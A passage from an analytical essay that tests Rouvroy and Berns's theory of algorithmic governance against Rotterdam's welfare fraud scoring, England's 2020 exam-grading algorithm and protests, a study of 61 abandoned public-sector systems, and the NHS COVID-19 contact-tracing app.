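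Rouvroy and Berns consider mining the newest step because it starts from no hypothesis. This is partly true of Rotterdam, where the team offered the software 367 facts about each person and the training program picked 97, nine of which had most of the influence on the scores. But the results still needed interpreting. In an early version of the model, claimants recorded as living outside Rotterdam, in places such as Breda or Suriname, were far more often irregular. The team saw that this was useless for prediction. Someone living in Breda can't get welfare in Rotterdam, so the file must have read "Rotterdam" until an investigator discovered the real address and entered it, which made the address a result of the investigation the model was meant to predict. Spotting this required knowing how officials filled in the files, and the team then had to reconstruct what the city had known about each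 person on the day before the investigation.

Rouvroy and Berns expect interventions to target people's surroundings more and more, so that people never meet a rule they could break. Their example is an airline website that offers a customer a flight to Pisa for €180. She looks elsewhere, and when she returns half an hour later the price is €230, because the site has classed her as a captive traveler who will buy before the price rises again. She acts on reflex, before she has worked out what she wants. They note that the price goes back to €180 if she changes computers, so she still has some room to disobey. In Rotterdam, by contrast, the city sent a letter and an official asked questions.

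### A double that its owner never meets

The double is why Rouvroy and Berns think privacy law addresses the wrong problem. They worry less that a system knows too much about people, which is the usual concern, than that it is indifferent to them. In their account, power now acts on a combination of correlations too detached from the person for her to have any relationship with it. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam could not dispute her score the way a defendant can dispute a charge. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 investigation by the city's audit office, found that a recipient could not get a proper view of the algorithm's part in her being called in. The journalists' experiment illustrates such a double. They could turn a man into a mother of two by editing a row of data, which changed his score but nothing in his life.

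Rouvroy and Berns contrast the norms in these systems with the norms of law. A legislature states a law publicly before anyone acts on it, and a person can break it and take the punishment. A statistical norm forms from people's behavior and changes with it, and nobody states it in advance. In Rotterdam, ordinary law set out who could receive welfare and what recipients had to report, while the rule about whom to suspect was statistical. In the 2017 trial, 56% of the people drawn from the highest scores shared the costs of their home with other adults, against 16% of the random group. Sharing a home is legal, and no council had voted to treat it as a reason for suspicion. A person could follow every published rule without learning that sharing a home counted against her.

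Old suspicions had entered the new scores through the theme investigations, so the norm did not arise from the data alone. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes trace the model's categories through the history of Dutch welfare and find norms about race and gender already in them. They argue that the city could have identified the bias before using the model by studying these categories. Rotterdam's code also included a script to test whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but city officials confirmed that nobody had used it. In a follow-up report quoted in a Gemeente Rotterdam council paper, the audit office complained that civil servants had been left to settle questions of value that belong to elected politicians, such as which risks are unacceptable. Rouvroy and Berns are therefore right that nobody debated the norm, but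 people could have done so.

### Pre-emption and false alarms

Rouvroy and Berns describe this kind of power as directed at the future. It pre-empts what someone might do, whereas a criminal court deals with what she has done. As with the life insurer, pre-emption leaves the prediction untested.

Rotterdam's score was a guess about a person's present situation, which investigators then checked. City officials said the model "does not detect fraud but estimates the risk of it", according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. That description is fair, so the city was not practicing pre-emption in the strict sense. But an investigation can still hurt a person it clears, and the trial suggests that people who had been cleared could still get high scores. All 151 people in the top group had been investigated before, against 31% of the random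 group. The team's table lists an earlier "negative" investigation for 88% of the top group, a term the report seems to use when investigators found nothing. The table doesn't show whether the earlier investigation raised the score.

Among people with high scores, 8% had left welfare for work or study by the time the city came to select them, against 3% of the random group. The team suspected that the model was also predicting success, and worried about sending fraud investigators after people whom caseworkers wanted to encourage. It proposed adding a second score for the chance of finding work, so that the office could give those people a last push. The proposal closely fits Rouvroy and Berns's claim that such a system absorbs its own errors, because it responded to the first profile's mistake about these people by adding a second profile.

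Their claim about false alarms fits Rotterdam less well. They argue that in the prevention of fraud, crime or terrorism, a false positive (an innocent person whom the system flags) never counts as a failure, because the aim is to catch every guilty person, however many innocent people are flagged. This may describe airport security, but the Rotterdam team wanted as few false positives as possible and accepted that it would miss more irregular cases. This was mostly because it was short of investigators and false alarms wasted their time, although the project's goals also included sparing people who follow the rules.

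Rouvroy and Berns are right about the standard of success. The team had decided beforehand that the trial would succeed if investigators found a larger share of hits among the high scorers than in the random group. The share was larger, so the trial counted as a success even though investigators found no reason to stop a benefit or reclaim money for 90 people in the top group.

The rest of the case fits poorly with the picture of a system that adapts perfectly in real time and improves with every use. Because of a mistake in the data delivery, the benefit records in the 2017 trial were half a year old. Officials had to drop 242 of the 700 people selected by the model and the random draw, including 85 whose benefits had already ended and 85 whose benefits were suspended. The city retrained the model once a year and changed its choice of inputs four times before abandoning it. Margaret Mitchell,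 an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called the result "essentially random guessing". In the nearby municipality of Nissewaard, according to another government answer to the Tweede Kamer, a welfare algorithm gave different results for the same input, and the municipality stopped using it.

None of this weakens the bypass claim, which doesn't depend on accuracy. It does undermine the further idea that rule by profile gives people no opportunity to see it fail. An audit office, a newsroom and the city's own staff all saw it fail, and van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam, which had paused the model in 2021, discontinued it in 2023.

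### Disparateness, and what the law could do

The article ends with its most difficult idea, disparateness, which comes from the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon by way of Gilles Deleuze. Simondon's favorite example was eyesight. The left and right eyes receive slightly different flat images that can't be laid on top of each other, and the brain resolves the mismatch by seeing depth, which neither image contains. Simondon thought that people, too, become who they are by working through tensions between things that don't match. He called this individuation and thought it couldn't happen if everything already fitted together.

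On this view, the gap between a person and her profile is worth keeping. The woman with the sick mother, from the example at the start, did something that spring that her file could not have predicted, and she has to explain it to someone who doesn't yet understand. Rouvroy and Berns argue that such occasions give rise to individuals and to a shared world, which they call "the common", and that people address one another because they do not coincide. A system that uses every departure from the profile to refine it removes these occasions. It splits the person into many profiles, but they all refer back to her own past tendencies and don't bring her into contact with anyone else.

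Rouvroy and Berns place their hope of emancipation in the gap between individuals and their statistical representations, but they say they have not worked out how to use it. They ask three questions about whether freedom could survive under such a system and leave them unanswered. Their one practical suggestion is that people should learn about this gap, even in technical detail. In Rotterdam the journalists did this for the claimants, and it took them two years.

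In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy defends the features that make courts look worse than algorithms, including their slowness and inefficiency. A trial gives people time together in a room to dispute what a rule means, form their own account of what they did, and call one another to answer for it. Profiling goes straight from data to action and leaves no time for this. The remedy is therefore due process, in the full sense of an occasion to appear and speak, and its slowness is part of its value.

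Existing law offers much narrower protection. European data protection law already protected people against significant decisions made solely by automated means, but Rouvroy and Berns point out that it covered only data about identifiable people, while profiling can use anonymous data. In Rotterdam the word "solely" is a bigger obstacle. An official was always involved between the score and the loss of a benefit, so the city could say that no machine had made the decision. A rule based on Rouvroy's argument would also have to cover the choice of whom to investigate, for example by requiring the city to tell recipients why they were selected and to hear from them before sending anyone to their homes.

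Rouvroy is wary of the usual demands for fairer and more open algorithms. The abstract of *Algorithmic realism vs the matters of law* distances itself from criticism of bias, poor transparency and lack of accountability, which it calls "retro-critique". She worries that such criticism still treats the profile as a picture of the person that should be made more accurate. If Rotterdam had removed the bias, the scores would have been fair, but claimants still couldn't have responded to them.

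### Whether officials listened any better

Caseworkers compare less well with the model than the bypass claim requires. The city also selected people through tips, random draws and theme investigations, none of which involved asking them anything before they went on a list. The young men it investigated because of their neighborhood had also been profiled, though without a computer. The older selections were not accurate either. In Gemeente Rotterdam's 2018 report, 27% of investigations of men living alone led the city to stop or reclaim benefits, as did 25% of investigations of women living in someone else's household. The figure for an earlier random draw was 24%.

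Any hearing came afterward, in the interview with the investigator, and in the trial the method was the same for everyone. The woman could have explained about her mother in that interview, and the score did not take that chance away. Nobody has measured how often an explanation changed the outcome in Rotterdam, so it is unknown whether officials listened well or whether they listened less after 2017. The national record is not encouraging. In the childcare benefits scandal, which broke in 2019, Dutch authorities had pursued parents, and an algorithm was only one of the methods they used to choose whom to investigate.

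The model did make selection harder to contest. A man whose neighbor reports that he works at the market on Saturdays can say that he was only helping his brother. A theme investigation rests on a category that anyone can name, so residents can ask their councilors why the city is picking on young men in one neighborhood. A score from 500 trees gives the recipient no claim to deny and the councilor no category to object to. The bypass therefore became more complete at the point of selection, while the quality of the interview did not change.

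The files did include some of what recipients had said for themselves, in caseworkers' notes of their conversations. Some notes ran to thousands of words and included copies of emails. For an early version of the model, the project team reduced each word in the notes to its stem and added counts of about 1,400 common words as columns in the data, but the predictions did not improve. Anything the woman had said about her mother would have entered the model at most as word counts. A language model can read such notes instead of counting their words, but the reasons it gives may not be its real ones.

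### Harkens's objection

Rouvroy presents algorithmic governmentality as different from neoliberal government, which shapes people into the subjects it needs, such as enterprising people who manage their own risks. Harkens (2018), in *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, thinks she overstates the difference. He argues that algorithms are instruments whose effects depend on the thinking behind their use, which today is mostly concerned with markets and costs. Predictive policing, for instance, is usually promoted as a way to send scarce officers where they are most needed. He borrows the phrase "government at a distance" from the sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose, who used it for indirect rule that links calculations in one place to actions in another. Algorithmic systems do produce the subjects they need, he says, because they need only people who take part in the market with a little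 self-knowledge, accurate or not.

The Rotterdam papers support him. The project's stated aim was efficiency, and its business case projected extra savings of about €2 million a year from some 3,000 investigations, or roughly €670 each. The team measured quality by the hit rate at a given volume because that measure was useful in business. Even the introduction to the interview with Rouvroy calls the transformation she describes "neoliberal-driven".

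Rouvroy and Berns have a good reply, some of it already in their article. They write that algorithmic rule further entrenches an old liberal ideal, in which government seems to disappear because it governs "on the basis of reality" instead of imposing a plan. They add in a note that the law's way of addressing people may be the exception over a longer history. So they do not claim a break in aims, but the part the governed person plays does change. A benefit cut for refusing a job, a typical neoliberal instrument, works only if the recipient knows about it and changes what she does. The Rotterdam score worked just as well on someone who had never heard of it. She could not have lowered it by being enterprising, because she did not know which of 315 facts had raised it.

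That reply works for the score, but the score was only one part of Rotterdam's welfare policy. The city also required recipients to learn Dutch or risk losing money, which treated them as people who respond to incentives. It then used the language test as an input to the score. A person who had not yet passed was up to twice as likely to be flagged, so the city was governing the same people through both incentives and profiling.

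Harkens also disagrees with Rouvroy about accuracy. She sets aside whether the predictions work, while he thinks critics must expose the errors, because an algorithm has authority only as long as people believe it is objective. He argues that people who have seen its contradictions find it hard to trust it blindly again. He would like lawyers to expose these errors in court, even by letting the other side use an algorithm as evidence so they can pick it apart. The Rotterdam case supports him on tactics. Newspapers covered the model because of its bias and poor accuracy, and the city gave bias as its reason for suspending it. Rouvroy's decision to set accuracy aside still matters, because critics who rely on errors have little left to argue once the errors are fixed.

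### The Hague and Amsterdam

A court had already ruled on a larger system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). This national program let public bodies combine their records, such as tax, benefit and housing data, on the residents of chosen areas and flag people who might be committing fraud. Two of the areas, Bloemhof and Hillesluis, are in Rotterdam. A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the union FNV joined them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could verify how it worked. The government did not appeal.

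The case is the nearest thing to the trial that Rouvroy describes. The state had to account for itself in court, and it lost because it would not show its reasoning. The case and the protest that ended England's exam-grading algorithm later that year both show that resistance is possible, contrary to the passages in which she and Berns make it sound impossible. But the judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim and objected to the means, so other cities could go on scoring people, and Rotterdam used its own model for another year.

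When the audit office criticized that model in April 2021, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a civil rights organization, wrote to the city council. They asked the city to stop profiling until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully, and to help recipients with their paperwork instead of using fraud algorithms on them. The model's target ignored intent, so the irregularities could include mistakes. If many of them were mistakes, help with paperwork might have prevented some. The city's executive accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations, which concerned responsibility, transparency and fairness. Officials later told Lighthouse that they were redesigning the model to be transparent, easy to explain and free of any appearance of bias. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, a trade press report, describes the audit office's follow-up as much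 milder than its first verdict. The city was getting better at scoring people, but the discussion no longer covered whether it should score them.

Amsterdam went furthest in this direction, as the title of Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests. The city left out sensitive inputs such as nationality, chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and tested for bias. When an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, the developers reweighted the training data to correct it. They also consulted the Participation Council, a body that represents welfare recipients. Its members objected to the project itself because they did not want the city to treat people who applied for help as suspects. Making the model fairer did not address that objection.

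Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was again biased, this time against Dutch citizens and women, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city then dropped it. The people the model would have scored had objected before the pilot began, but the city stopped only when the model failed the city's own tests.

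## England's 2020 exam grades: an algorithm withdrawn after protest

In England, objections from the people being scored worked much faster. In August 2020, school pupils protested against an algorithm that had just set their exam grades, and the government dropped it within four days. If the foreclosure claim is read strongly, this should not have happened.

Most pupils in England who want to go to university take A levels, exams at 18 that are graded from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Universities usually offer a place on condition that the applicant gets certain grades. On 18 March 2020 the government canceled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange for grades to be awarded without exams and to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

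### How Ofqual calculated a grade

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got in the exam and a ranking of all the pupils at the school taking that subject, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

If Ofqual had awarded the teachers' grades as they stood, A* grades would have risen from 7.7% of the total in 2019 to 13.9%. Nearly all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have put pupils at the stricter ones at a disadvantage. Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their pupils more, because research suggests that teachers compare pupils better than they forecast grades. For larger classes it kept the ranking, set aside the teachers'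 grades, and used statistics to decide how many of each grade the school would get.

Suppose 20 pupils at a school take A-level biology in 2020, and a total of 60 took it there in the previous three years. Two of the 60 got an A and none got an A*. Hannah, one of the 20, is the best biology pupil the school has had for years, and her teachers rank her first and propose an A*.

The calculation starts from the school's record, c, which is the share of past pupils who got a given grade or better. For an A* that is 0%, and for an A or better it is 3.3%. The next step corrects for any difference in ability between this year's class and the earlier ones, going by their results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Ofqual sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade and worked out how often each band went on to get each A-level grade. In its example table, 36.1% of the top band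 got an A*, against 0.5% of the fifth band. Averaging these chances over a class gives the share of A*s it would get if its pupils did as well as similar pupils nationally. Hannah is in the top band and her classmates are in the fourth or lower, so the figure for her class, q, is about 2.2%. For the 60 earlier pupils, who included one from the top band, the figure, p, is about 1.0%. The predicted share is then

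P = c + r(q − p)

where r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could trace, this year or in the past, whichever is lower. If it traced all of them, r is 1 and the predicted share of A*s is 0 + (2.2 − 1.0), or 1.2%. That is about a quarter of one pupil in a class of 20, so nobody gets an A*. The same calculation for an A or better gives 5.9%, which is one pupil. Hannah is first in the ranking, so she gets the A, one grade below what her teachers proposed. The pupil ranked second gets a B at best.

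Hannah's own GCSE results hardly helped her, because they made up only one-twentieth of her class's average. If she had attended a school where a fifth of biology pupils usually got an A*, and her class had been as strong as earlier ones, four of its 20 pupils would have got an A*. Hannah would have been among them even if her teachers had ranked her fourth.

One more step could have changed Hannah's grade. Ofqual used the school's prediction and the pupil's rank to place every pupil in the country on a common scale of marks, then set national grade boundaries so that the totals for each subject were close to the national prediction. Hannah would have had about 572 marks on this scale, and an A* started at 600 before any adjustment. A pupil at 599 could easily have moved up, but Hannah was probably too far below the boundary.

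The formula was unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual made an exception for them. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the combined entry of past years, an average that leans toward the smaller number. If the result was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended those grades with the formula's prediction, and from 15 up it used only the prediction. A school that entered three pupils every year had an average of 4.5 and kept its teachers' grades, while one that entered ten had an average of 15 and received the predicted grades.

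When Ofqual ran the method on 2019 data, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But schools had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so the test used the order in which pupils had actually finished, which assumed that schools would rank them perfectly. Hannah's result was also accurate by this measure, even though a difference of one grade can decide whether a pupil gets a university place.

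### Whose grades fell

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teachers had proposed, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. About 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. Results overall still rose slightly, with 27.6% of entries getting an A or A*, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019.

The share of entries with an A or A* rose from 43.9% to 48.6% at independent (private) schools, but only from 20.5% to 20.8% at sixth-form and further education colleges. Part of this difference may be ordinary year-to-year variation, but small classes are the most likely reason for most of it. Ofqual expected teachers' optimism to remain in the grades of small classes, and chose not to offset it because that would have lowered grades in large classes still further. About 72% of the schools and colleges teaching Latin had few enough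 pupils for the teachers' grades to stand, and the share of As and A*s in Latin was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In mathematics those figures were 9% and 0.4 points.

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group of pupils. Its *Annex Q* (2020), which compares the teachers' grades with the final ones, shows that the adjustments were similar on average for richer and poorer pupils, though richer pupils lost more at A and A* and poorer pupils lost more at the lower grades. Hannah would still have a complaint, because her grade depended on how 60 strangers had done before her.

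### Four days in August

Scotland had just abandoned a similar scheme, and on the day before the English results Williamson promised that pupils could appeal using a mock exam. Ofqual published its conditions for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours. The next day hundreds of pupils marched against the grades, some chanting "fuck the algorithm". On 17 August Ofqual and the government agreed to award the teachers' grades instead. Wales and Northern Ireland also reversed course, and Meadway (2020), in *‘Fuck the Algorithm’*, called the reversals a major victory for the thousands who had protested. The calculated grades never counted against GCSE pupils, whose results were due on 20 August. The head of Ofqual resigned on 25 August.

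openDemocracy's *Trapped in a code* suggests that officials assumed the word "algorithm" would reassure people that the results were objective and fair. *#FuckTheAlgorithm* (Benjamin, 2022) treats the protesters' chant as a turning point in how people imagine algorithms, from something that happens to them to something they can resist. It is hard to measure whether that change lasted, though the effect on grades can be measured.

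Each pupil kept the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual explained in *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 38% of A-level entries in England therefore got an A or A*, against about 25% the year before. In 2021 the government canceled exams again, and Williamson told Parliament that it would trust teachers rather than algorithms. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 44% that year. Exams returned in 2022. Ofqual lowered grades in two steps, and by 2023 the share was about 27%.

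The grade inflation that Ofqual had warned about did happen, and took three years to undo. Universities had to find room for applicants they had already turned away, and a pupil who got a B in 2023 might have got an A for the same work in 2021. No one could identify the individuals who lost out from the inflation, whereas UCAS, the university admissions service, counted 15,000 pupils whose first-choice university had rejected them because of the calculated grades.

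### Which questions the protest reopened

Outsiders had little chance to challenge the plan before results day. Ofqual had consulted the public on its principles in the spring, but the minister had already set the aim of keeping the usual spread of grades. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with the model but withdrew when it saw the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted its experts to sign. Ofqual gave schools a film and a factsheet about the method but held back the precise details until results days. In its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020), it said that some schools might otherwise work out their grades early.

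Even so, they made it a national political issue within a day or two. This refutes the strong form of the foreclosure claim more clearly than the Italian income meter did, because the changes in Italy took a decade and came mostly from politicians and a regulator.

The result is more mixed on whether objections changed the system's aim or only its settings. Ministers gave up one aim, a stable spread of grades, but only for three years. They kept the other, ranking pupils so that universities could choose among them. The protesters mostly accepted this second aim too, since they wanted the grades their own teachers had given them, which also sort pupils. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) complained at the time that the debate had centered narrowly on a technical review of the system, although people had chosen its purpose, its data and the weight it gave to the past.

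The political geographer Louise Amoore raised the deeper objection in her Guardian article *Why ‘Ditch the algorithm’ is the future of political protest* (2020), arguing that the model rested on the political idea that a person is only as good as her circumstances dictate. But the link between schools and results is much older than the model. In 2019, when pupils sat exams as usual, 43.9% of entries from independent schools got an A or A*, against 19.8% from comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. No comparable protest followed. An exam lets a pupil like Hannah do better than her school's past results, which seems to make the gap between schools easier to accept.

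This counts against blaming the algorithm for the narrow debate. In a normal year, exam boards also use pupils' earlier results to predict a national spread of grades, and set grade boundaries to match it closely. Few pupils know this. By doing the same thing openly, and school by school, Ofqual made people argue about a practice they had lived with for years. Morozov's warning better describes what happened after 17 August. Restoring the teachers' grades solved the immediate problem, and people stopped arguing about the gap between schools.

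### Sixty-one abandoned systems

One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, is the broadest collection of similar cases. It covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had canceled or paused. In 2020 the team asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They wrote a short report on each system and recorded every factor that had contributed to the decision to cancel or pause it. For 12 of the systems they also read court papers and audits and sought interviews, speaking to 23 people in all.

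Half of the 61 systems were already in use when officials stopped them. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums in advance, mostly on facial recognition, 9 ended after a trial, and 3 ended during planning. Most cases had more than one cause:

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the press | 24 |
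| Legal action, including bans by city councils | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical official review | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

The most common factor in decisions to drop a system was whether it worked, a test that doesn't question the task itself. Los Angeles County, for example, tested software to predict which children were in danger and dropped the idea after a false positive rate of 95%. The bans on facial recognition in 13 American cities go further, because they apply even if the software improves. Some agencies stopped before they had scored anyone in actual use. A New Zealand minister gave up a plan to predict child abuse after critics objected, and the Danish government shelved a scheme for tracing vulnerable children after strong public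 criticism.

Redden and colleagues did not count the systems that stayed in use, so their list cannot show how likely a system is to be challenged. Their method also favors cases that newspapers had already covered. They say that the list may be incomplete and that in many cases few people knew a system existed until journalists reported on it.

### Scores that arrive one at a time

A defender of Rouvroy and Berns can answer that exam results are an exception. Every pupil in the country got them on the same morning, so a whole year group could compare notes. When a benefits office sends a letter to one household, the neighbours never see it. Scores delivered this way do not create a public, in the sense of people who know that the same thing has happened to them all. Rouvroy and Berns worried that profiling gives people fewer occasions to meet and argue, but results day gave pupils one.

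The slow cases in the Data Justice Lab's study support this. Australia's automated debt program, robodebt, ran for nearly four years and sent welfare recipients thousands of demands for money they did not owe. In Michigan, the MiDAS system reportedly produced 40,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud in two years. In both places, the accused had to prove their innocence. They usually started out alone and might reasonably have thought the mistake was their own.

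But separate delivery only delayed these disputes. Australians who had received the demands found one another through the Not My Debt campaign, and legal challenges eventually ended both programs. In Poland, job centers began in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they got. Campaigners, the data protection authority and the human rights commissioner all criticized the scoring. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018, and the government ended it in 2019. Lawyers and watchdogs achieved in five years what protesters had achieved in England, as they also did with SyRI in the Netherlands. The defender's reply is strongest for systems that nobody has noticed yet, which are missing from any list.

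### When people contest a system

The grades were easy to fight partly because of their timing, but also because pupils could compare them with the predicted grades that schools had already shared for university applications. A pupil who expected an A* and got an A knew exactly what she had lost. By contrast, welfare recipients in Rotterdam did not know their scores, let alone what a different method would have decided.

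Ofqual's report runs to more than 300 pages, but the basic rule was also easy to understand and repeat: a pupil's grade depended on how her school had done before. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm?*, argues that a "critical audience" corrects biased systems better than efforts to make algorithms explainable. The English case partly supports him, but the audience still needed a formula to criticise, and it had one because Ofqual published it. Publishing all 500 of Rotterdam's decision trees might not have led to a march, since they would have been much harder to explain.

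The pupils' position mattered too. Nobody suspected them of anything, so they could complain on television under their own names, whereas someone accused of benefit fraud risks her reputation by speaking up. They also had the support of parents, teachers and members of Parliament. Finally, the government had a replacement ready, because the exam boards already had the teachers' grades on their computers. Boston also had a replacement when it used an algorithm to redraw school bus routes and start times, partly to treat neighborhoods more equally. Parents protested that the new times would upset their working days and got the plan stopped, and the city could go back to the old timetable.

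These conditions come from a handful of cases, and a system that met all of them without drawing protest would be a counterexample. They still suggest what officials could change. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which would help journalists and auditors, but a claimant would not learn from them that her own file had a score. Rotterdam could have gone further by writing to all 30,000 welfare recipients on the same day, giving each of them her score and the facts that had raised it.

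## The NHS COVID-19 app: a technical fix that reduced infections

On 24 September 2020, the British government launched a contact-tracing app for England and Wales. It told people who had been near someone with the coronavirus to stay at home. Morozov had already called such apps solutionism. But researchers have since estimated that this one prevented hundreds of thousands of infections, so it is a harder case for him than Rotterdam's scores, which barely beat chance.

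### What Morozov expected

In a Guardian essay of April 2020, Morozov predicted that the pandemic would "supercharge the solutionist state, as 9/11 did for the surveillance state". He expected governments to adopt undemocratic practices and justify them in the name of innovation instead of security. He wrote that some people proposing apps wanted to use phones to watch people and punish rule-breakers, while others wanted to give people timely information so they would choose to behave well. He thought both groups were solutionist, because both wanted to steer individuals through their phones, which is easier than asking political questions about the causes of a crisis. In the pandemic, those questions might include why hospitals had so few spare beds and why some workers could not afford to be ill. He feared that apps would become the standard response to inequality and climate change too.

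Blay (2020), in *Corona Solutionism Misses the Point*, replied that the idea did not fit what was happening, at least outside the United States. But some arguments for pandemic technology resembled Morozov's description. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Price Worth Paying* (2020), for example, starts from a dilemma: governments can either keep the economy open and let many people die, or lock down and ruin the economy. Someone who accepts that choice will be drawn to a technology that promises a way out, and may not ask how much the state should pay people to stay at home.

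### Two strangers on a bus

Suppose Karen sits behind Tom, a stranger, on a bus for 20 minutes, and both have the app. Each phone broadcasts a random code over Bluetooth and changes it several times an hour. It also stores the codes it receives, with the strength of each signal. Two days later Tom tests positive, enters the result and agrees to warn his contacts. His phone uploads the keys that generated his codes. Karen's phone regularly downloads all the new keys, finds that some of its stored codes match, and estimates the risk from the encounter. Nobody in the National Health Service (NHS) learns that they met, and the app never tells Karen that the contact was Tom.

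The phone estimates distance from signal strength, which is a crude guide because a bag or a body also weakens the signal. It multiplies the length of the encounter by a weight for closeness and a weight for how infectious Tom probably was that day. With invented weights of 0.5 and 0.8, Karen's 20 minutes count as 8, so she gets an alert if the threshold is 6. If she had sat at the back, with a closeness weight of 0.1, the total would have been 1.6 and she would have received no alert. In *NHS COVID-19 app*, the app's lead scientist, Briers (2021), lists further factors for the setting, such as indoors or outdoors, and for the person, such as vaccination. At that time the weight for the person was 1 for everyone.

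This number describes 20 minutes on a bus, so the app keeps no lasting profile of Karen, but it also tells her very little. The essay *Contact tracing apps and solutionism* (2020) asks what someone would want to know before canceling everything for two weeks, such as how near the infected person was, for how long, and whether they had only passed by the window. The app could not provide most of this information, and Karen could not tell it that there had been a screen between her and the infected person. But she could switch off the tracing while she worked behind a screen, ignore an alert, or delete the app. The bypass claim therefore holds only in part, because the app could not take her reasons into account but left the decision to her.

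From late September 2020, people in England had a legal duty to isolate if a human contact tracer told them to, with fines starting at £1,000. An alert from the app had no legal force, because nobody knew who had received it.

### Who should hold the data

The government's first version of the app, which it tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, was centralized. If someone reported symptoms, their phone would have uploaded the codes it had *received*, and an NHS server would have calculated the risks and sent the alerts. Supporters wanted epidemiologists to have this data to spot false reports and improve the calculation. Privacy researchers objected that the state could use the server to work out who had met whom.

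Apple's limits on how iPhone apps can use Bluetooth in the background largely settled the dispute. In government tests, the first version of the app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. In June 2020 the government switched to a system designed by Apple and Google, in which each phone does its own matching.

The outcome contradicts Morozov's prediction in that the state ended up with much less data than it had wanted, so the app was a poor instrument of surveillance. It fits the prediction in that Apple and Google set the terms. In April 2021 they blocked an update that would have let infected users upload the list of places they had visited. Parliament passed no law on the app, although one of its committees had drafted a bill to protect the data.

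### Counting infections that did not happen

Chris Wymant and colleagues published the first evaluation of the national app in Nature in May 2021. The evaluation covered October to December 2020, when England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases. Kendall (2021), a co-author, explains in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that the app's privacy protections left the team with very little data, so they estimated its effect in two ways.

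The modeling starts from the alerts, of which there were about 1.7 million in this period, according to *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of how people discussed the app on Twitter. SPS's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, an NHS commentary, reports that about 6% of the people alerted later tested positive. That makes about 102,000 people, or 5% of recorded cases. The team then estimated how much these people reduced their contacts, how early they did so, and how many infections each would otherwise have caused.

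A rough calculation shows how such a small group could matter. If the 102,000 people cut their risky contacts by 60% for half of the time they were infectious, transmission would fall by about 1.6%. Preventing an infection in October also prevents the infections that would have followed from it. If each infected person infects one other every five days, there are about 18 rounds of infection in three months, and cutting every round by 1.6% leaves the total about 14% lower. The team's model estimated that the app prevented 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000, or about 13% of the cases there would have been without it.

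The other method compared neighboring local authorities with similar populations and restrictions. Cases were 2.3% lower for each extra percentage point of people using the app. On this basis, the app prevented 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000), or 24%. A UK government press release gave the figure as 600,000, while Oxford University's *NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app averted between 200,000 and 900,000 infections* (2021) gave a range in its title.

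Nobody ran a randomized trial, so both figures depend on assumptions. People who install a health app may also wear masks more often or have jobs they can do from home, and matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. The gap between the estimates may come partly from unmeasured differences and partly from real benefits that the modeling method leaves out, such as users avoiding crowds because they did not want an alert.

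An unplanned test provides better evidence. On 29 October 2020 a new version of the app lowered the risk threshold, and the number of alerts per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9. According to *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023), the app's estimated effect on cases then grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A sudden change in how careful app users were is unlikely to explain so large an increase. However, the modeling method counts alerts, so its estimate was bound to rise, and England's second lockdown began a week later, which makes the app's effect harder to isolate.

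### The first year

Kendall and colleagues extended the modeling method to the app's whole first year. They estimated that it prevented about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospitalizations and 9,600 deaths. They could not repeat the comparison between areas because people began to travel again in spring 2021 and immunity varied by area.

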